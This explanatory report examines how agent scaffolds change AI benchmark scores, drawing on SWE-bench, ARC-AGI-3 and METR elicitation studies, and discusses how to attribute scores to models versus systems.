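In fixing GitHub issues, elaborate scaffolds help strong models less than they help weaker ones. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands led mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 5.5 points with Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.8 points with Claude Opus 4.5. But on some newer and more open-ended tasks, the strongest models gain the most from elaborate scaffolds.

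### A shrinking lead on GitHub issues

Hu and colleagues compared leaderboard scores for the same model in mini-SWE-agent and in three fuller scaffolds, one of which is listed only as "Tools". The table also includes Guo and colleagues' scores for Opus 4.5.

| Scaffold | Model | mini-SWE-agent | Lead in points | Lead in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 13.6 | 0.57 |
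| OpenHands | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| OpenHands | Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 9.6 | 0.39 |
| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 4.1 | 0.18 |
| Tools | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 10.4 | 0.43 |
| Tools | Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 7.5 | 0.35 |
| Tools | Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 5.6 | 0.27 |

A stronger model leaves fewer tasks unsolved, so a scaffold has less room to add points. The last column allows for this. The log-odds of a pass rate p are

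ln(p / (1 − p))

On the log-odds scale, a gain of the same number of percentage points counts for more near 100% than near 50%. A rise from 50% to 60% is 0.41, while a rise from 90% to 95% is 0.75. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenHands scored 66.4% (log-odds 0.68) and mini-SWE-agent scored 52.8% (log-odds 0.11), so OpenHands led by 0.57.

If OpenHands had kept that advantage, it would have led by 11.7 points with Claude 4 Sonnet and 8.6 points with Opus 4.5. Having less room for improvement therefore explains only about 2 of the 8 points by which its lead shrank between the two Sonnet models. Faulty tests could put the real ceiling below 100%, but even with a ceiling of 85%, the advantage would fall by about half, from 0.78 to 0.40.

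However, these are leaderboard entries from different teams, and they cover only Claude models.

Hu and colleagues therefore ran their own test on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, with five Qwen models and five DeepSeek models. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 6.0 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 points with the strongest. This 3.3-point drop is weak evidence by itself, because it could easily be chance if 13% of outcomes change between reruns, as Liu and Han found on hard tasks.

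The run records suggest that the lead might shrink because stronger models waste less effort in the plain scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. The strongest Qwen model needed 44 steps per task there, about half as many as a mid-ranked one. It solved eight more of the 300 tasks in OpenCode, where it made more tool calls than any other Qwen model and read twice as much input as in mini-SWE-agent.

Newer models show a similar but looser pattern. micjm's *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (2026) analyses results that Ramp, a business-software company, published for 13 models. Each model ran in its vendor's scaffold and in a bash-only one. The table shows the three largest and three smallest losses, ordered by the models' scores on a general intelligence index.

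| Model | Index | Vendor's scaffold | Bash-only | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |

Across all 13 models, the index explained about 30% of the variation in losses (p = 0.051). A ceiling effect can't be the reason, because GPT-6.1 Terra started with a higher score than Opus 5.5 and still lost almost 10 points. The vendor may matter as much as the model's strength. OpenAI models had two of the three largest losses, and Claude models had two of the three smallest. Claude models also did well with a plain command line in the CAIS tests.

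### Thirty-five releases with one model

Developers keep adding to their scaffolds, but the additions do not always raise scores. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li et al., 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's scaffold for its Qwen models. Every release used the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B, which the researchers hosted on their own server so that it could not change. Each release attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, for 3,500 runs in total.

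Pass rates did not improve significantly over the 35 releases, and some early releases did better than later ones. Token use and tool calls nearly doubled. If reruns varied about as much as in Liu and Han's study, a steady rise of about 4 points across the series would probably have been statistically significant, but a smaller one could have gone undetected.

The experiment may understate progress for two reasons. Each run had a limit of 600 seconds, which probably cut off more runs in the later releases because they used more tokens. Alibaba may also have tuned those releases for newer Qwen models than the one tested. Releases with more new features did tend to score higher (a correlation of 0.44), but the researchers examined 22 factors, and one correlation of this size could be chance.

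The study tested only one model, so it can't show whether a stronger one would have gained less. It does show that a scaffold can grow for months without helping a fairly modest model fix bugs.

### Minimal scaffolds for strong models

Brilliantov and colleagues concluded that a strong model needs little scaffold for machine-learning engineering beyond a shell and a way to read and write files. With GLM 5.2, a single long agent session won medals in 62.5% of MLE-bench competitions. The best of four published scaffolds won medals in 47.1%, with the same hardware and time.

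The result also held on NatureBench, a newer set of scientific research tasks. The table shows how often each system's best submission beat the published state of the art on 40 tasks.

| Model | Single session | AiScientist | MLEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 21.7% | 17.5% | 10.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 26.7% | 27.1% | 11.7% |

AiScientist, which coordinates several agent sessions, roughly tied with the single session. MLEvolve, which calls the model for one reply at a time, did much worse.

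The scaffold still matters, because the basic agent session itself brought the study's largest gain. But with GLM 5.2, model calls for one session cost $12.12, compared with $1.95 for AiScientist, because the session kept resending its long history. Brilliantov and colleagues acknowledge that they may have tuned their own system more carefully than the others, although they fixed bugs in the published scaffolds before testing them.

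*Freehand* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that a scaffold's fixed rules support weak models but hold strong ones back, because developers choose the rules before the model has seen the task. These rules include timeouts, prescribed workflows and compaction thresholds.

Their scaffold, also called Freehand, leaves these decisions to the model. Zeng and colleagues give it a prompt of about 200 words that prescribes no workflow, and a shell in which it sets its own timeouts. The model edits its own context instead of waiting for automatic compaction. A meter shows what the model has used so far.

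In tests of models from three frontier families in five domains, Freehand scored higher than the vendor's own scaffold in all 11 settings, by 5.1 points on average and at 49% lower cost. It also beat a bash-only scaffold that kept a fixed workflow and fixed timeouts, so removing typed tools cannot fully explain the gain.

*FreeHand Agent Harness Explained* (alokrm, 2026), an AI-assisted summary of the project's documentation, reports that the vendors' scaffolds again beat Freehand with lower-tier models, by 5 to 7 points. This matches the CAIS tests, where the smallest GPT-5.4 model gained most from Codex.

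A small replication, *The harness that decides least wins* (Alfred and Bob, 2026), did not find the reversal. It ran Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 on eight tasks in two scaffolds built for the study, one with fixed rules and one modelled on Freehand. Both models passed every attempt in the Freehand-style scaffold. In the fixed-rule scaffold, Haiku failed two of 16 attempts and Opus failed one. All three failures came from a 35-second build deliberately paired with a 20-second timeout. The remaining tasks were too easy to show whether fixed rules help a weaker model.

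Freehand is itself a scaffold, and its 5-point gain over Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI means the choice of scaffold still affects frontier models' scores. The best design seems to have changed. The team that built Freehand made the comparison and may have adjusted Freehand to these kinds of task.

### Where stronger models gain more

Scaffold gains fell steadily across Hu and colleagues' Qwen series, but rose and then fell across their DeepSeek series. OpenCode hardly improved on mini-SWE-agent for DeepSeek-R1, the weakest model. It helped the intermediate models more, but for DeepSeek-V4-Pro it scored 34.3%, almost the same as mini-SWE-agent's 33.7%. A benchmark ceiling does not explain the near tie, because about two thirds of the tasks were still unsolved.

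A model may need some minimum ability before it can use a complex scaffold. DeepSeek-R1 averaged only 8 tool calls per task in OpenCode, half as many as in mini-SWE-agent, while DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 74. But Fan and colleagues found that planning and typed tools helped their smallest model most. Whether a weak model gains from a scaffold may therefore depend on how hard the scaffold is to use.

On two other benchmarks, the models that gained were the stronger ones. Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 70 tasks from ProgramBench and on the 54 tasks of GitTaskBench, where the agent must work out how to use an existing repository to reach a goal. On ProgramBench, only the newest models, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better in OpenCode. On GitTaskBench, the benefit began with Qwen3.6-Max in the Qwen family and DeepSeek-V3.1 in the DeepSeek family.

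These samples are small, and the exact turning points could be chance. The gains on the full ProgramBench are better established:

| Scaffold | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 42.9 | 45.1 |
| OpenCode | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Claude Code | 52.3 | 52.8 |

The same two models gained 0.7 to 2.7 points from OpenCode on GitHub issues, but 7 to 9 points when they had to rebuild a program. The step limit may explain some of the difference. Hu and colleagues cut it from 1,000 to 300 on ProgramBench, and a model can make more tool calls per step in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

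Strong models' scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 also varied widely between scaffolds in Li and colleagues' study, but the differences reflect how well each model suits a particular scaffold more than any general benefit of fuller scaffolds.

### Scaffolds written by automatic search

Strong models also gain a lot from programs that redesign the scaffold. *Don't Train the Model* explains that Meta-Harness gives a coding agent the code, run records and scores of earlier scaffolds. The agent repeatedly proposes an edit, which the system then tests. A blog post about the method, also titled *Meta-Harness*, reports that it beat the best handmade scaffolds in text classification, olympiad-level mathematics and Terminal-Bench 2.0. *StarHarness* (2026) describes a similar search that raised scores on three business benchmarks by 20 to 35 points and cut costs by 17% to 53%.

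The blog post's subtitle calls this "Automating the Benchmaxing Loop", and the main objection is that a search that keeps whatever scores best can fit the scaffold to the quirks of one benchmark. It can also pick a scaffold that scored well by luck. If reruns change 13% of outcomes, the best of 20 equally good scaffolds would look about 5 points better than it is on 89 tasks with one run each. Running the winner again removes the luck but not the fit to those tasks, so *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of such methods, recommends testing evolved scaffolds on altered versions of a benchmark.

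*Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu et al., 2026) avoided the most obvious form of the problem by evolving its scaffolds on one set of tasks and testing them on another. Each cell shows the score with mini-SWE-agent, then with the evolved scaffold.

| Held-out tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench (spreadsheets) | 76.0% → 77.0% | 83.0% → 84.0% |
| AppWorld (using several apps) | 75.0% → 91.1% | 96.4% → 94.6% |
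| USPTO (planning chemical reactions) | 31.0% → 56.0% | 50.0% → 66.0% |

The average gain was 14.0 points for DeepSeek and 5.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger model on all three benchmarks. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, gained 18.4. So even the cleanest evidence for automatic search fits the idea that gains shrink as models improve. But Sol still gained 16 points on chemistry, where it had solved only half the tasks. Some of that gain may come from knowledge of chemistry rather than from running the agent better, because the evolved scaffolds also include notes and experience from the training tasks.

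### Training, saturation and new tasks

One explanation for the decline is that developers have trained models to do what scaffolds used to make them do. Ye and colleagues showed that this can happen. While Qwen3.5-9B worked in mini-SWE-agent, a second agent checked each proposed action against the evolved scaffold's guidance and corrected it when necessary. They then trained Qwen on the corrected runs and removed the guidance.

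In plain mini-SWE-agent, the model averaged 23.3% before training and 44.3% after. The untrained model reached only 41.7% with the evolved scaffold, so training had moved the scaffold's whole benefit into the model. Training also cut token use by 27% to 86%.

For frontier models, the evidence is indirect. Hu and colleagues suggest that models may have been trained heavily on GitHub issues because the benchmarks are so popular. Some scaffold parts exist to offset one model's weakness. Anthropic added full context resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed strong "context anxiety", a tendency to finish too early as its context window fills up. A later model without that tendency would gain nothing from the resets.

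Saturated benchmarks explain a different part of the evidence. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Kimi K3's scores in three scaffolds differ by only 1.7 points, from 96.0% to 97.7%. In log-odds that is 0.57, the same as OpenHands' old 13.6-point lead. On the 51 hardest tasks, where there is more room, Dan and colleagues found these results:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | PI | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 43 | 44 | 44 |
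| Kimi K3 | 45 | 41 | 45 |
| Inkling | 29 | 21 | 32 |

Inkling, the weakest of the three models, has by far the widest gap here too. Saturation therefore makes strong models' gaps look smaller than they are, but even without it, their gaps are smaller than those of weaker models. Saturation also cannot explain the decline on SWE-bench Verified, where scores were between 53% and 78%. Memorised fixes might explain it.

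Scaffold gains can return on new tasks, as they did on ProgramBench, but not on every new and difficult task. On NatureBench, which is also new and difficult, the more elaborate scaffolds brought strong models no clear benefit. One difference is that the task-specific subagents used on ProgramBench gave the model a testing method it did not reliably use by itself, whereas the scaffolds that failed to help in machine-learning engineering mostly managed a search the model could already carry out.

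If training is the main cause, the gap on ProgramBench should close as developers train models on similar tasks. Repeating Hu and colleagues' comparison on the next few Qwen and DeepSeek models would test this, as long as scores stay well below the maximum.

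## Does a score belong to the model or to the whole system?

A benchmark score belongs to a system, meaning one model in one scaffold, and is weaker evidence about the model alone. A 2026 analysis of nine agent benchmarks estimated how reliably they rank whole systems and the underlying models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for systems and from 0.15 to 0.84 for models.

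A company choosing a coding agent will use the model and scaffold together, so it only needs to know which pair works best. A researcher asking which of two models is more capable needs to know whether the difference in their scores would persist with other scaffolds.

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues point out that people read the same score as a property of the model, a sign of the field's progress, or a property of the agent they might deploy. They argue that only the last reading is well defined.

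### Why there is no unique way to divide the credit

The CAIS results for two sizes of GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro show the problem.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% |

Moving from nano in Terminus-2 to the full model in Codex CLI adds 17.3 points. If the model changes first, it adds 13.1 points and the scaffold adds 4.2. If the scaffold changes first, it adds 14.7 points and the model adds 2.6. The model therefore accounts for 76% or 15% of the gain, depending on the order, and nothing in the scores favours either order.

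Averaging the two orders attributes about 8 points to the model and about 9 to the scaffold, but averaging is just a convention. The orders would agree only if the change of scaffold helped both models equally, and Codex helps nano by 10.5 points more than it helps the full model.

### Generalizability theory

Psychologists developed generalizability theory to measure how much a test result depends on the conditions of the test. When several examiners grade the same pupils, one who lowers every grade equally does not change the ranking, but one who likes a particular pupil's style can.

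Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, treat models as the pupils and scaffolds as the examiners. They assume that the log-odds of solving a task are a sum of separate effects:

average + task + model + scaffold + (task × model) + (task × scaffold) + (model × scaffold)

Each effect has a variance, σ², which measures how much it differs from case to case. The subscripts M, S and T stand for model, scaffold and task. σ²_M measures how much models differ on average, σ²_MS how much some models suit some scaffolds better than others, and σ²_TM how much a model's relative strength varies from task to task. The remaining randomness, σ²_e, is fixed at π²/3 (about 3.3), which is standard for this kind of statistical model.

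If every model attempts t tasks in each of s scaffolds, the reliability of the model ranking is

R_model = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MS/s + σ²_TM/t + σ²_e/(s·t))

The numerator is the signal, and the other terms in the denominator are noise that can change the ranking. Adding tasks shrinks only the terms divided by t, so it does not reduce the model–scaffold term. The fraction omits the scaffolds' own variance, σ²_S, because a scaffold that helps every model equally does not change their ranking.

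For ranking whole systems, a good match between model and scaffold is part of the signal:

R_system = (σ²_M + σ²_S + σ²_MS) / (σ²_M + σ²_S + σ²_MS + (σ²_TM + σ²_TS + σ²_e)/t)

Suppose, for example, that σ²_M and σ²_S are both 0.6, σ²_MS is 0.4, σ²_TM is 0.8, σ²_TS is 1.0 and σ²_e is 3.3. With 50 tasks, the reliability of the system ranking is 1.6 / 1.702, or 0.94. The reliability of the model ranking depends on the design:

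| Scaffolds | Tasks | Runs per model | R_model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.75 |

In this example, 100 runs spread over four scaffolds rank the models better than any number of runs in two.

### Results for nine benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues applied the method to 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covered 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They counted each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model. Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models.

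Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. Reliability was lowest for Online-Mind2Web, a test of browsing live websites, where it would rise only from 0.148 with the existing 300 tasks to 0.153 with unlimited tasks.

The study also estimated how well two randomly chosen scaffolds would agree on the relative strength of the same models. The estimate was 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) and 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard (0.631 to 0.947). Agreement was high on CORE-Bench Hard even though Claude Opus 4.5 gained 36 points there from a change of scaffold. If models differ widely in ability, most of them can keep their ranks even when a few scores change a lot. Hardy and colleagues note that testing closely matched frontier models lowers reliability even if the benchmark itself is good.

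These figures concern rankings. The scores themselves were substantially less reliable on every benchmark, which matters when a company or regulator compares a score with a fixed threshold. A scaffold that lowers every model's score by 10 points doesn't change the ranking, but it can move a model below the threshold.

### Too few scaffolds

The main weakness of the analysis is that it has too few scaffolds per benchmark to estimate the variation between them well. Six of the nine benchmarks had two scaffolds, and the other three had three. On USACO, a set of programming-olympiad problems, only one of 13 models ran in both scaffolds. Pooling the benchmarks helps only a little because 11 of the 13 scaffolds each appear on only one benchmark.

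The pooled estimates are also uncertain. The standard deviation between scaffolds was 0.79 in log-odds, almost the same as the 0.78 between models. But the 95% interval for scaffolds runs from 0.06 to 1.74, which is too wide to tell whether scaffolds or models vary more.

HAL's generalist scaffold may also have affected the results. It is the only scaffold that connects most of the benchmarks, and it was probably incompatible with several OpenAI models. If so, model rankings would probably differ less between established scaffolds than these estimates suggest.

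This uncertainty also affects Zhang and colleagues' "Binding Constraint Thesis", which holds that scaffolds often matter at least as much as the choice among leading models on long tasks. They say that testing each model with each scaffold could refute it. In Dan and colleagues' experiment on SWE-Bench Pro V2, the model explained more of the variation in outcomes than the scaffold did, which counts against the thesis. This result does not fully refute it, because one of the three models was clearly weaker than the others and the benchmark was close to saturated.

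### Remedies and their costs

Suppose an evaluator has ten models, five possible scaffolds and 100 tasks, and runs each combination once.

| Method | Runs | What the scores compare |
|---|---|---|
| One standard scaffold | 1,000 | Models in that scaffold |
| One bash-only scaffold | 1,000 | Models using a command line |
| Each model in its best scaffold | 5,000, plus 1,000 to retest | The best system found for each model |
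| Average over all five scaffolds | 5,000 | Models across those five scaffolds |
| Full disclosure | No extra runs | Systems, with their differences described |

A standard scaffold, such as SWE-bench Pro's SEAL scaffold, is inexpensive and removes one source of difference between entries. However, the design choices in any standard scaffold suit some models better than others, and the resulting scores don't show what the models could achieve with a better scaffold. Repeating the test in the same scaffold would not reveal this bias, because the same models would benefit each time.

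A bash-only scaffold is easy to inspect and reproduce, and it avoids most vendor-specific tools. But it isn't neutral. Fan and colleagues found that some models depend on typed tools much more than others.

Testing each model in its best scaffold avoids penalising a model for an unfamiliar interface. But if an evaluator tries five scaffolds, the highest score is partly luck, so the evaluator should retest the best-scoring scaffold on new tasks. This method also favours developers who have more time to tune their scaffolds.

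Averaging a model's scores over several scaffolds comes closest to measuring the model alone. Zhang and colleagues recommend that experiments of this kind also report the size of the interaction between model and scaffold, and how many pairs of models change order from one scaffold to another. Running fewer tasks on each scaffold can keep the total number of runs from rising, but someone still has to install and check every scaffold. A faulty scaffold can distort the average, as HAL's generalist scaffold might.

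Zhang and colleagues want developers to describe how a scaffold builds the context, handles tool calls and verifies output, which needs no extra computation. Small details can matter. In one of their examples, adding a search subagent called WarpGrep raised SWE-bench Pro scores by just over 2 points and changed whether MiniMax 2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 ranked higher. But disclosure alone does not show how much of a gap between models the scaffold caused, so they also require model comparisons to use either one fixed scaffold or a planned comparison of several.

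Spreading tasks over more benchmarks helps show which model is the best agent across many kinds of work. Hardy and colleagues estimate that, with the same total number of tasks, using all nine benchmarks instead of one raises reliability for this purpose from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. The combined results would not show which model is best at one kind of work, such as fixing GitHub issues.

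### Reporting which decisions the scaffold makes

A scaffold can perform so much of the task that the score contains almost no information about the model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found an extreme case in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench (*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, 2026). The agent has to download trade records page by page, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and totals, and submit the result.

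The benchmark's original scaffold did all of this automatically. Kimi and Claude models both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The grader also checked only the form of the submission, not the data, so invented records scored the same as correct ones.

The proposed remedy is to report a level with each score:

- **L0:** the scaffold makes every important decision.
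- **L1:** the scaffold handles routine steps, and the model decides whether to retry or skip after a fault.
- **L2:** the model makes all the decisions and submits the result itself.

At L2, the grader compared the records with the correct ones, and eight models scored from 0.974 (Claude Fable 5) down to 0 (Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B). In a test with seven of the models, changing only the scaffold or only the grader did not separate them properly.

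As a general rule, a score belongs to the model only if the model makes every decision the benchmark is meant to measure. Otherwise, the evaluator should let the model make those decisions or report the score as the whole system's. A score from Agentless is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can decide what to do next, because the program fixes the order of the steps.

The levels are coarse, and L2 tests copying as well as judgement. The model has to copy out all the cleaned records, so a weak model can score zero through clerical errors. L1 was meant to separate these problems, but no model chose to skip in any of 120 runs, so the results gave no information about that decision. In full coding scaffolds, many more decisions are divided between the model and the scaffold, and a list of those decisions would be more informative than a single level.

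### The ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Its score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs it, barred custom scaffolds from the official leaderboard and gave every model the same system prompt, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. ARC Prize wanted to measure the model's general intelligence, not the human intelligence behind a purpose-built system. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handmade scaffold and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

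OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) challenged the official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

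OpenAI argued that evaluators should use these settings because its products use them. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but neither setting contains a strategy for the games. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings in its official scores to keep comparisons fair.

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. Under its testing policy, the Standard scaffold lets a model carry forward notes it selects, while a Provider Adapter uses the context management designed by the model's developer. ARC Prize says the two "answer different evaluation questions" and promises to label them separately. By default, neither includes extra tools such as code execution. Other systems can go on a separate community leaderboard, where most scores are self-reported.

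ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and total costs for both conditions, including these:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |

Reasoning effort greatly affects both score and cost in the Standard scaffold, but hardly affects them with the adapter. This may be because the model in the Standard scaffold has to work out the game again at each move without its earlier reasoning.

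ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a scaffold that let the model write and run programs. The model built maze solvers and other tools for individual games. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, partly because the human testers had no code interpreter.

The scaffold also affects which company leads. The next table combines the scores Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* with Claude's higher score from ARC Prize's *Results* page.

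| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The results page does not label the scaffold, but Claude's 97.7% presumably comes from the adapter, since it is well above the Standard score. Claude leads by 11 points with the Standard scaffold. With the adapter, GPT leads by about 2 points and all three models score close to the maximum.

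The Standard scaffold applies the same rules to every company's models, but those rules may lower some models' scores more than others. For example, OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning, so removing it tests them under unfamiliar conditions. The Provider Adapter removes that disadvantage, but the score then also measures each company's context management.

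## How should evaluators look for a model's best performance?

Evaluators should fix faults in the setup, try more than one scaffold and raise the budget until the score stops rising. Researchers call this work elicitation. Even a careful search gives only a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone else may find a better scaffold. But a scaffold tuned to a benchmark may make a model look more useful than it is.

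### Why a score is a lower bound

If a model solves a task without cheating or unusual luck, it can do that task. If it fails, the cause could be the model, the scaffold or chance. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that in many agent evaluations, tool-use errors account for more than half of failed tasks. Conflicting instructions can also lower scores. In one evaluation, the benchmark's prompt called for the agent to abstain, while the scaffold's prompt encouraged it to return as much as possible.

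Looking for a model's best performance matters most when a safety decision depends on the model lacking a capability. A developer might release a model with light safeguards because it solved few hacking tasks. Someone who steals or misuses the model can then try other scaffolds and spend more on each attempt.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed adding a safety margin to the measured score. In its example protocol (METR, 2024), the developer measures the model, adjusts the score for improvements others could make later, and compares the result with a threshold set for each decision, such as deployment. The evaluators have done enough elicitation if another team could not "rapidly and predictably improve" the score.

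### Time horizons

METR often reports a model's capability as a time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to the podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026). The model may finish such a task much faster than a person would.

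METR's 2024 protocol has a simple formula that shows how success rates translate into a horizon. It sorts tasks into levels by length, starting with 1 to 4 minutes, then 4 to 16 minutes, and so on. L is the sum of the average success rates at all levels, and the horizon in hours is

H = 4ᴸ / 60

A model that solves 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks at the first five levels, and none above them, has L = 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. Adding 0.5 to L doubles the horizon, so a scaffold could double it by raising the success rate by 25 points at each of two levels. For its later estimates, METR instead fit a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths.

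### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR normally measures horizons with two scaffolds of its own, which drew the objection that commercial scaffolds might do much better. In February 2026, METR tested this with two models. One of its scaffolds is a plain ReAct loop. The other, Triframe, does more work before each action:

1. An adviser, which is a separate call to the model, suggests a strategy.
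2. Several actors propose actions in parallel.
3. Several raters compare the proposals, also in parallel.
4. The scaffold executes only the highest-rated action.

METR already had results for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, which preliminary measurements suggested were the better pairings. It then ran each model in its vendor's scaffold.

| Model | METR's scaffold | Vendor's scaffold | Bootstrap samples in which the vendor's scaffold led |
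|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% |

A bootstrap repeatedly draws new samples from the existing results and recalculates the horizons each time. For Opus 4.5, each scaffold led in about half of these samples. For GPT-5, Triframe led in most of them, but the difference was not statistically significant. How often a scaffold led does not measure the size of its lead, so there could still be a moderate difference.

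METR also read transcripts, the full records of runs, for tasks on which the vendors' scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, did much worse. The grader had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and METR rescored them. Because METR checked only these tasks, any bias this introduced probably favoured the vendors' scaffolds.

The token budget could also have been too small. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per task, and its score in Claude Code was still rising near the limit. METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary horizon barely changed.

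Some failures came from habits suited to working with a person. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan to a poor solution and submitted it instead of trying another approach. Further prompting the models not to give up early might have improved results with both scaffolds, and METR described its connections to them as "rough around the edges". METR also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might suit Codex better.

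METR concluded that the vendors' scaffolds probably make no huge difference for other recent models either. Its earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had found no major improvement from them. The choice between reasonable scaffolds can still matter, since Claude Opus 5 later scored 27 points higher in OpenHands than in PI on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

### Scaffold gains as months of progress

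Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks double about every 3.6 months. If a scaffold multiplies a model's horizon by r, the gain is therefore worth

3.6 × log₂(r) months

of progress. A 10% longer horizon is worth about two weeks, a 50% longer one 2.1 months, and a doubling 3.6 months. A scaffold that multiplied every model's horizon by the same factor would raise the whole trend without changing the doubling time. The doubling time changes only if newer models gain more or less than older ones.

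The horizons are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Such errors matter less when comparing two scaffolds on the same tasks, because both horizons use the same human times.

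A measured horizon can also be too high. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol passed 270 hours when disputed runs counted as successes. METR considered none of its three estimates robust.

Evaluators can also express the gain from a better prompt, tool or scaffold as the extra training compute that would bring the same improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues made this comparison in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses it to explain why elicitation matters in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025), citing gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times as much training compute. That range covers elicitation techniques in general, not just scaffolds.

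### Sorting failures

In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) advises evaluators to improve the agent on development tasks, measure it on separate test tasks, and then sort the remaining failures into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The scaffold cuts off part of the instructions | Fix it, even during the final test |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult concept | Try to fix it on development tasks, then count any that remain |
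| Trade-off | The agent checks every step and runs out of tokens | Use either treatment |

A model might fix the Django bug correctly but lose credit because it miscounted the lines in its patch. That failure would be spurious, since the scaffold could produce the patch itself. It would be a real failure if the model could not work out why `$` accepts a final line break.

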